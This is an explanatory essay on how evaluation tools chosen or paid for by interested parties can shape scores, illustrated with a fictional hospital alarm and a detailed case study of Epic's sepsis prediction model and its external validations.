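# When the evaluation tool comes from a party with a stake in the result

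## What an evaluation tool decides, and who can have a stake in it

An evaluation tool is whatever turns a product's behaviour into a score: a rule for what counts as success, a set of test cases, a metric, a cut-off, a person or program that grades the answers, and the software that runs the test. Hospitals rely on such tools when buying alarm systems, as do customers and regulators when comparing AI models. Often an interested party, meaning a person or organisation that gains or loses by the result, has designed, chosen, set up or paid for the tool. That party is usually the product's maker. The resulting score may be sound, but it is hard to tell because every tool contains choices that competent people would make differently, and those choices can change whether the product passes.

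An imaginary hospital alarm warns staff when a patient may be developing a serious infection. A hospital tries it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom turn out to have the infection.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hospital's patient-safety office worries about missed infections, so its tool passes any alarm that catches at least 75% of infected patients. This alarm catches 80 of 100 and passes. The head of nursing worries that staff who hear too many false alarms will stop responding, so her tool passes an alarm only if at least half of its warnings are right. Of this alarm's 170 warnings, 80 are right (47%), so it fails. The office and the head of nursing used the same records, and both calculated correctly.

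The two tools rest on different measures. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) derive both from a table like this one in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here the 47% that troubled the head of nursing. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on testing AI written by a group of government bodies, describes the same dilemma in hiring software, where one employer wants recall, so as not to miss strong candidates, and another wants precision, so as to screen out weak ones.

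### The choices inside a tool

The 100 infections in the table depend on an outcome definition, the rule for which cases count as true positives and from what moment. A patient might count as infected when a laboratory finds bacteria, when a doctor records the diagnosis, or when someone starts antibiotics. Suppose 30 of the 80 patients the alarm caught were already on antibiotics when it sounded. An evaluator who treats those late warnings as misses gets a sensitivity of 50%. One who drops the 30 patients from the trial gets 50 out of 70, or 71%. Either way, the product now fails the safety office's test, even though the alarm has not changed. The case of the sepsis model made by Epic, a hospital-software company, involves a disagreement of this kind.

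Next comes the question of which cases to include. This matters most for PPV, which depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition. Monaghan and colleagues give the formula, which they credit to the statisticians Altman and Bland:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the alarm's sensitivity fixed at 80% and its specificity at 90%, 1,000 patients give these results:

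| Prevalence | Infected patients | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When the condition is rare, the healthy patients are so numerous that even a small error rate among them swamps the correct alarms. The head of nursing's verdict flips at a prevalence of about 11%. A trial on a slightly sicker ward would have passed the product. For this reason *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for makers of diagnostic devices, warns against comparing tests by their predictive values unless the study populations had the same prevalence. (Sensitivity and specificity are steadier, though Monaghan and colleagues note that they too can shift from one population to another.)

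The source of the test cases also matters. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for medical prediction models, asks that test patients not overlap with the patients whose data trained the model, and that they resemble the people on whom doctors will use it. External validation goes further by testing a model on data from places that took no part in building it, and it is most convincing when people other than the maker do the testing. Test and training data can overlap for language models too. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tried GPT-4 on easy programming puzzles from the website Codeforces. It regularly solved those posted before 5 September 2021 and none of those posted afterwards, which suggested that it had memorised the older ones. A test using only the older puzzles would therefore have given a much better result than one using only the newer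 ones.

An evaluator must also choose the unit of analysis, meaning what to score as one case. Suppose the alarm recalculates each patient's risk every hour, and an infected patient's score crosses the alarm threshold in 6 of the 24 hours before the infection begins. The alarm succeeded if the whole hospital stay is one case, but it was right only a quarter of the time if each hourly prediction is a case. For healthy patients, scoring by the hour makes the alarm look better. One false warning in a 120-hour stay makes the whole stay a false positive, but fewer than 1% of the hourly predictions are wrong. Anyone who reported sensitivity by stay and specificity by hour would be using the more favorable unit for each measure.

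There are many metrics to choose from. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The best known is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The imaginary trial contains 90,000 possible pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, so an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the infected patient had the higher score in 76,500 of them. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk estimate from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would make even women at extreme risk appear safe, but would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. They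 still recommend reporting it as a measure of how well a model separates cases from non-cases. But they hold that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because it doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Those costs bear on the choice of threshold, the score at or above which a system raises an alert or declares a match. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Monaghan and colleagues cite a study of 2,162 men who had a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer, which used a test based on the level of a blood protein relative to the size of the gland. At a threshold of 0.08, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%; at 0.15, they were 72% and 57%. No statistic can settle which threshold is better. Van Calster and colleagues insist that this is a medical decision about how many needless interventions are worth one necessary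 one, and doctors disagree about it. For the ovarian cancer model, clinicians from different countries chose thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless major operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting 3 for every 2. A person with a stake in the result could pick any threshold in that range and give a respectable reason.

An AI model's score depends heavily on the test setup, including the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget the model gets. The International Network's guidance adds less obvious settings, such as whether the model's safeguards are on and which company's servers run it. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. If a model solves a task half the time and its tries are independent, it scores 50% with one try and 97% with five tries when only one has to succeed. The guidance also tells evaluators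 to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another, and it calls not doing this one of the "most common and consequential" mistakes in this kind of work.

Someone or something must then mark the answers. In the hospital, it may be a doctor reading charts. In AI testing, it is increasingly a model grader, an AI model that scores other models' answers. The International Network advises checking the grader's marks against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who want to automate marking may favour qualities that a machine can easily score over the ones they set out to measure.

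Last, the evaluator decides what to report. Collins and colleagues wrote their 27-item checklist because reviews kept finding studies of prediction models that omitted key details or put "spin" on their results. AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, are no better documented. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results.

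Eriksson and colleagues take from this literature the view that no benchmark is neutral. This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because any tool has to define its outcome and draw its line somewhere, and the safety office and the head of nursing both had good reasons for their choices. The concern is more serious when the person making those choices gains from a particular result.

### Conflict of interest, and what it is not

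The standard account of that situation comes from medicine. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, distinguished a primary interest, which a person's professional duties determine, from secondary interests such as income. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 Institute of Medicine report that draws on Thompson's work, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. In an evaluation, the primary interest is a true account of how the product performs. The secondary interest may be sales, promotion or recognition, and it is usually legitimate in itself. Policies concentrate on financial interests because they are easier to measure than the others.

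By this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone. If the alarm's maker sets the threshold for its own trial, it has a conflict even if it picks the value every doctor there would have picked. Identifying a conflict therefore describes the situation without accusing the people in it.

Bias is an actual distortion of the result, and it can occur without bad intent. Suppose doctors employed by the maker review the unclear charts knowing which patients set off the alarm, and lean towards calling those patients infected. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest argues that unintentional bias of this kind can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because people do not know that their behaviour has changed.

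An error may arise without anyone's stake in the result causing it. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs with high accuracy. Most of the positive training images showed patients who already had a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain without anyone intending it.

Fraud is deliberate. An employee of the maker who deletes the 20 missed patients from the trial records, raising sensitivity to 100%, has falsified the data. Once an interest has distorted a professional's judgment, the National Academies treat this as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct, which calls for different procedures.

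People with a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge their work and leave their finances alone. The National Academies answer that most people who depend on a result cannot check it, that the few who can may do so only after the harm is done, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. The last point applies especially to evaluation tools. The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict partly by how much discretion the person has. Their examples from clinical trials are deciding which patients are eligible, what counts as an end point, which statistics to use, and what to report. The alarm's evaluation involves nearly the same choices. They add that the more closely a study follows standard methods, the less room there is for improper influence.

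### Who has a stake, and how it gets in

The model's maker has an obvious stake in the result, and so do its funders. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes investors who steer capital towards models with high benchmark scores. Investors who have already put money in also have a reason to want the next score to be high. Outside evaluators can acquire a stake too, when they take fees from the companies they assess or sell them other services. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that where companies can shop around for an evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

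Some parties, such as rivals, gain from a bad score. *IBIB* (2026), for example, compares AI systems for businesses. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems and paid for the study, and they rank eleven products from other companies, several of them competitors. They disclose all this and concede that readers cannot check the private test material. Readers therefore know which results would benefit Iterate.ai but have little means of finding out whether that interest affected the ranking. Critics may also gain from a bad score if they have built a reputation on a product's failures or depend on funding that follows alarming results. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid both paying evaluators for a favourable finding and paying them more for finding more failures.

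A buyer can also have a stake in the result after the purchase, which is easy to overlook. A hospital manager who signed a large contract for the alarm has reason to hope that the hospital's own evaluation will justify the purchase, even though the hospital seems to need the truth most.

A party with a stake in the result can influence an evaluation in four ways. The most direct is to write the tool. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI testing, lists what an author controls: which capabilities the test covers, which it emphasises, which failures it leaves out, and when to retire questions that have become unfavourable. The party can also select among evaluations made by others, as the maker of the imaginary alarm would if it advertised the safety office's verdict and never mentioned the head of nursing's. It can configure a tool that someone else designed by setting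 the threshold, prompts or number of attempts. Finally, it can pay the evaluator, who may make every choice alone and still know who will decide on the next contract.

One party can influence a result by several routes at once. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the companies that build the most advanced AI models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how results are interpreted. Some of these routes are easier to detect than others. Readers can see an author's choices in the tool if the author publishes it, and they could identify a generous configuration from a full log of settings. Selection is harder to spot because the tool the company picked may be flawless, and the evidence lies in the tests the company passed over. Payment may leave no trace in the tool.

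## The Epic sepsis model: the maker's figures and the outsiders' figures

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment can save lives, but the usual signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher then at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but are often unsure while it is developing.

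### Version 1 and how it spread

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used at the time of the dispute. Its first sepsis model was a penalized logistic regression. A logistic regression gives each fact about a patient a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. Epic's model used demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. It estimated each patient's percentage chance of sepsis as a score from 0 to 100 and could update the score every 15 minutes. Epic built and checked the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters took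 place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

Hospitals had good reasons to switch on Epic's sepsis model. Federal agencies judge them partly on their sepsis rates, and clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening. Researchers had published many other warning models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Epic's model was built into software that doctors and nurses already used all day, and the company did not charge for it. By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers using the model, which together represented hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

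Epic put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on its internal documentation and on results reported jointly with some of the health systems using the model. Singh told Contagion (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, 2021) that it was hard to know how far to trust the model's confidential information sheet, because the developer alone decided which tests to run and what to report.

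*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 stays in 2017 at five Colorado hospitals. It counted a stay as a sepsis case if it had any diagnosis code for sepsis, which 18% did. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. With the alert threshold at 5, the model caught 66% of cases and had a PPV of 44%. However, patients reached that threshold a median of 7 hours after their first lactate measurement. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis, so in many cases staff may already have suspected it before the alert.

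Eight of the nine authors worked for the University of Colorado or its health system. The ninth, Nicholas Bruce, listed Epic as his affiliation. Epic cited this paper when it defended the model in 2021, and MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) described it as the work of researchers at University of Colorado Health, without mentioning Bruce. His involvement is a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it made the product look better. The AUROC reported in the paper was below Epic's own range.

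### What the Michigan researchers found

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and identified sepsis in 2,552 (7%). They calculated an AUROC of 0.63 for the model, well below Epic's range.

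They also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It therefore caught 843 cases, and the other 6,128 stays with an alert were false alarms. The remaining 29,775 stays had neither sepsis nor an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
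| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Positive predictive value is 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Specificity is 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%.

Some news reports, including MedCity's, misinterpreted the AUROC of 0.63 to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly. At this threshold, it classified 80% of stays correctly, since most patients had no sepsis and set off no alert. A model that never raised an alert would have done better, classifying about 93% of stays correctly.

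The false alarms burdened the staff who received them. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, told an interviewer that warnings of possible sepsis appeared two or three times a day. MedCity News repeated his example of a patient with a fast-worsening lung disease, whose shortness of breath and rapid heart rate triggered alerts. Habib thought the warnings distressed nurses by making them wonder each time whether they were failing the patient.

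The low PPV should not have completely surprised Epic's customers. An Epic report quoted in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. Michigan's 12% at a threshold of 6 is only somewhat lower than the first of those figures. Colorado's PPV was higher, at 44%, partly because sepsis was more than twice as common in its sample. If Michigan's sensitivity and specificity had held at Colorado's prevalence, the PPV would have been about 30%. The larger disagreement was over the AUROC, which measures how well the model separates patients with sepsis from patients without it.

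### Two definitions of sepsis

Singh traced that disagreement to the outcome definition. Epic had trained and tested its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments, so a billing code is an unreliable sign that a patient was septic. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's account, the company had built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, though clinicians miss some cases.

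The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to those that federal health agencies use. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria. They also counted stays with a sepsis diagnosis code, but only if the patient had shown two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. They removed scores that came too late to be predictions.

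Even so, according to the university's account, Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use. As with the imaginary hospital alarm, neither side had miscalculated, but here the company selling the software chose the more favourable definition.

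Differences between hospitals probably explain some of the gap too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study, with researchers from Oregon and Washington University, which found that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Large university hospitals like Michigan's attract such patients. But version 1 also did poorly in a later test covering 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. It caught 15% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median alert came at the same time as the sepsis.

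### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. A spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that the model had been shown to identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. Its purpose, the spokesperson said, was to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and by the study's own numbers it would probably have picked up 183 such patients. Epic said the researchers had skipped the analysis and tuning that should come before any real use, and had set a threshold that flagged a large number of patients. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could look up the accuracy measurements and information about training on a company website.

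The 183 patients are the strongest part of this reply. They had sepsis that the model flagged, and they had not received antibiotics by three hours after its onset. Over the study's ten and a half months, they amount to about four patients a week at one health system. Because hours can matter in sepsis, a hospital could reasonably accept many false alarms to have such patients flagged.

In the same study, the model issued alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 38 for each of the 183 sepsis patients it flagged who had not received timely antibiotics. It also missed most of the patients with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients it missed got timely antibiotics anyway. The other 40%, nearly 700 people, got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged roughly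 one in five of the patients whose treatment was late. The 183 are an upper limit on how many patients the alerts could have helped, because an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

The argument about tuning is weaker as an answer to the main finding. The adjustment Epic described in its statements was choosing a threshold to suit each type of user. The threshold greatly affects the number of alerts, and Michigan's choice is open to dispute, but moving it cannot change an AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Tuning in a broader sense may well have helped some hospitals. Several told the medical news site STAT that patients had benefited after they refined the model, though this took at least a year.

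Epic also cited studies of what happened after hospitals switched the model on. It said that deaths among sepsis patients had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, and by 7% at Yale. (It had earlier given Prisma's figure as 4%; the two figures could both be right if the earlier one was in percentage points.) In Prisma's study of 11,512 stays, the model had an AUROC of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 86%, far better than at Michigan, but Prisma's researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic had done. They compared deaths before and after the alerts went live, so the model's effect is hard to separate from that of anything else the hospitals changed in the meantime. Epic (2021) also publicised a study, which it called independent, that found patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment.

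These studies measured patient outcomes, whereas Michigan's measured the model's accuracy. An alarm's effect on patients also depends on how staff respond to it. A mediocre alarm may still improve care by making staff think about sepsis more often, while a very accurate one may achieve nothing if they ignore it. So the favourable reports on outcomes do not refute the AUROC of 0.63, nor does that figure show that the model harmed anyone. Epic was right that its customers could inspect the formula, but a hospital cannot learn from the formula how the model will perform on its patients. Outsiders could see neither the formula nor the accuracy figures unless a customer published them. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), the journal's editorial on the Michigan study, called for external validation before hospitals put such models into wide use.

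### Payments to hospitals

On 26 July 2021, a month after the Michigan study, the STAT reporter Casey Ross published an investigation of Epic's algorithms. STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review that week, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The money came through an "honor roll" that Epic had started in 2017, which offered hospitals hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if they began using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades. Employees of several large health systems also told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify the condition in advance and often raised false alarms.

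Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and encouraged features that save lives. It said members had to run an early warning model for sepsis because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals, but they could use another company's model or their own. If so, the programme did not pay hospitals to prefer Epic's model over a rival. It could still have favoured Epic in practice, since a free model already built into the record system is the easiest way to meet the requirement.

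Glenn Cohen, a Harvard specialist in health law, told STAT he objected to Epic boasting about its adoption rates when it was in effect paying for adoption. A hospital manager who sees hundreds of other hospitals using a model may take that as a sign that it works, but their adoption is weaker evidence if some of them had a financial reason to join. A hospital that receives the money would also have something to lose by concluding that the model should be switched off. There is no suggestion in Cohen's objection or Becker's summary that Epic paid anyone for a favourable validation study.

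### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company was recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, and was changing its definition of sepsis onset to a more widely accepted one. These changes addressed two of the main criticisms of version 1. Version 2 also switched to gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This method can capture combinations of symptoms that a weighted sum misses.

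Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported the first large outside test across several health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. Andrew Wong had led the 2021 study, Singh was again a co-author, and none of the sixteen authors listed an affiliation with Epic. All four health systems had tuned version 2 to their own past patients. The researchers collected its scores in live use from the moment each system installed it, while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. For both versions, they defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, a clinical standard that requires evidence of a suspected infection and failing organs.

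The table shows the results for version 2 when each hospital system set its threshold to catch 60% of cases. On Epic's advice, the prevalence figures leave out patients whose sepsis began in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
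| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had told the researchers that its own tests at three sites gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86. One of the four outside results is just below that range, one is inside it and two are well above it. Critics who had found the maker's figures for version 1 much too high thus came close to confirming its figures for version 2, or even found them modest. Version 1 managed only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters and did worse than version 2 at every site. (For Epic's figures, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company, so a reader still cannot look them up.)

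A model with a good AUROC can still have a low PPV. Between 74% and 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Michigan's PPV of 13% was almost the same as version 1's 12% in the 2021 study. Version 2 caught more of the cases there, 60% compared with 33% for version 1, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, obtained similar per-patient figures at Tufts Medical Center, with an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%.

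Wong and colleagues note that they could not tell how version 2 performs in a hospital that has not tuned it. They also note that the live alerts may have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help identify a suspected infection, so the alerts could have helped create the cases they then appeared to predict. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study also did not measure whether version 2 saves lives. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

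### The pooled results, and the question of motive

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, have since combined the outside tests of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). They found 22 studies from January 2018 to August 2025, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, close to what the Michigan researchers had found in 2021. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's figures, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. For the models that predict sepsis, unplanned readmission and the need for end-of-life care, they fell below Epic's reported range of uncertainty. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and it pointed to the 2026 results for version 2,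 which appeared too late for the Northwell search. That is a good reason not to apply the 0.65 to the current product, but it doesn't support the figures Epic gave customers for version 1.

Some observers see the affair as a matter of honesty. *AI Transparency*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, has the word "deception" in its title and quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that Epic had "walked back on its claims" after years of presenting the model as ready to use. Michael Pencina, the director of Duke AI Health, told STAT more mildly that Epic and other developers had "used the environment to their advantage".

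The pattern of errors gives this suspicion some support. If a company's mistakes were random, outsiders should find its models better than advertised about as often as worse, yet the Northwell averages were all lower than advertised. But scores tend to fall even without bias when a model is used outside the hospitals where it was developed, because it has learned some of their treatment and billing practices, and other hospitals have different practices and patients. A company with nothing to sell could have produced the same results by training on billing codes, which are cheap and available for every patient.

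Other evidence suggests that Epic does not generally inflate its scores. Singh's group also tested Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns of patients who are getting worse, and found it as good as the company claimed. Epic's figures for version 2 of the sepsis model held up when the same critics checked them. Singh asked people on Twitter not to "dunk" on Epic, and attributed the discrepancy to Epic's unusual choice of billing codes. He still thought the company's work needed closer scrutiny than most, because Epic controls the platform on which hospitals run such models and also makes its own.

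Epic had a conflict of interest, as any company does when it tests its own product, and the outcome definition it chose gave the model a better score than a clinical definition would have. These facts don't show why Epic chose that definition. To show that Epic chose it to help sales, a critic would need evidence that the company had compared the two definitions and knew which one favoured the model.

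## How the outcome definition and the metric change the score

Epic's figures for version 1 and Michigan's figures came from different hospitals and used different definitions of sepsis, so we can't tell from the gap between them how much the definition alone mattered. To measure that, several teams have tested Epic's two models by keeping the model and the patients the same and changing only the scoring rule, and some of the differences they found are large enough to make a strong product look useless.

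### Which predictions count

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). For each stay they took the model's highest score, because an alarm with a fixed threshold sounds as soon as the score reaches it. They did the calculation three times, changing only the point in the stay after which they ignored scores. Sensitivity and PPV are for a threshold of 6.

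| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first AUROC is above the range Epic gave its customers, and the last is slightly worse than chance. The last PPV is about 5%, roughly what staff would have achieved by picking patients at random.

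A hospital could reasonably use the first rule to count its sepsis patients afterwards, but the rule is worthless as a measure of early warning because it credits the model with high scores that came after the patient already had sepsis. The second rule is common in research but less fair than it looks, because clinicians often act before a patient formally meets the definition. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by then.

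Those orders create a problem called label leakage. A label is the correct answer that a model should predict, and leakage means that information about the answer has got into the model's inputs. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the model's score rises once the order enters the patient's record. An hour later, a laboratory result comes back and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator using the second rule counts the high score as a successful prediction because it came before the onset, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

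Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Stopping earlier also gives the model less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If that is a fair guide, the harder task caused more than half of version 1's decline, and losing the clues in clinicians' orders caused the rest.

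Version 2's score drops much less under an earlier cut-off. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each of the four health systems they studied. Epic could therefore report version 2's results under the strictest of the three rules with a slightly lower AUROC.

Neither PPV nor AUROC reveals a timing problem by itself. Rolnick and Weissman (2019), in *Early Warning Systems*, noted that a PPV of 50% means that half the alerts concern patients with sepsis, but does not show whether those alerts came before or after staff could have recognised the sepsis.

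### Patients or predictions

The choice between scoring whole stays and scoring separate predictions can matter as much as timing. Tuttle and colleagues scored version 2 both ways on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not affect treatment. Scored by stay, it had the AUROC of 0.86 and PPV of 14.5% already mentioned. To score separate predictions, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one instead of 6.

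Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient for a while after one has sounded. When each alert was followed by eight hours of muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. The researchers suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, block later alerts that would have been correct.

The per-patient score is higher partly because the method treats people with and without sepsis differently. For example, patient A might develop sepsis 40 hours after admission, with alarms at hours 3, 12, 21 and 36. Patient B might go home after 5 hours without triggering an alarm.

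The evaluator looks up when A's sepsis began, which nobody on the ward could have known in advance, and keeps only the scores from the eight hours before it. The highest of these becomes A's score, so the alarm at hour 36 counts as a success. The three earlier alarms fall outside the window and are not counted. B never develops sepsis, so the evaluator takes the highest score from the whole stay, which was short and gave few chances for a false alarm. The AUROC then compares the two patients' scores, and the model ranks them correctly. If each prediction counted separately, A's three early alarms would be errors.

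B is typical of the patients in this study. The median stay was 4.7 hours for those without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it.

The length of each window affects the result even for a model that knows nothing. Suppose a program gives every patient a random number each hour. The evaluator takes the highest of m numbers for a patient with sepsis and the highest of n numbers for a patient without. The largest of all m + n numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so the patient with sepsis comes out higher with this probability:

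AUROC of random numbers = m / (m + n)

With an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis and four-hour stays for the others, random numbers produce an AUROC of 8/12, or 0.67. If the others stay 24 hours, the AUROC falls to 8/32, or 0.25. Real risk scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect on a real model is smaller but in the same direction.

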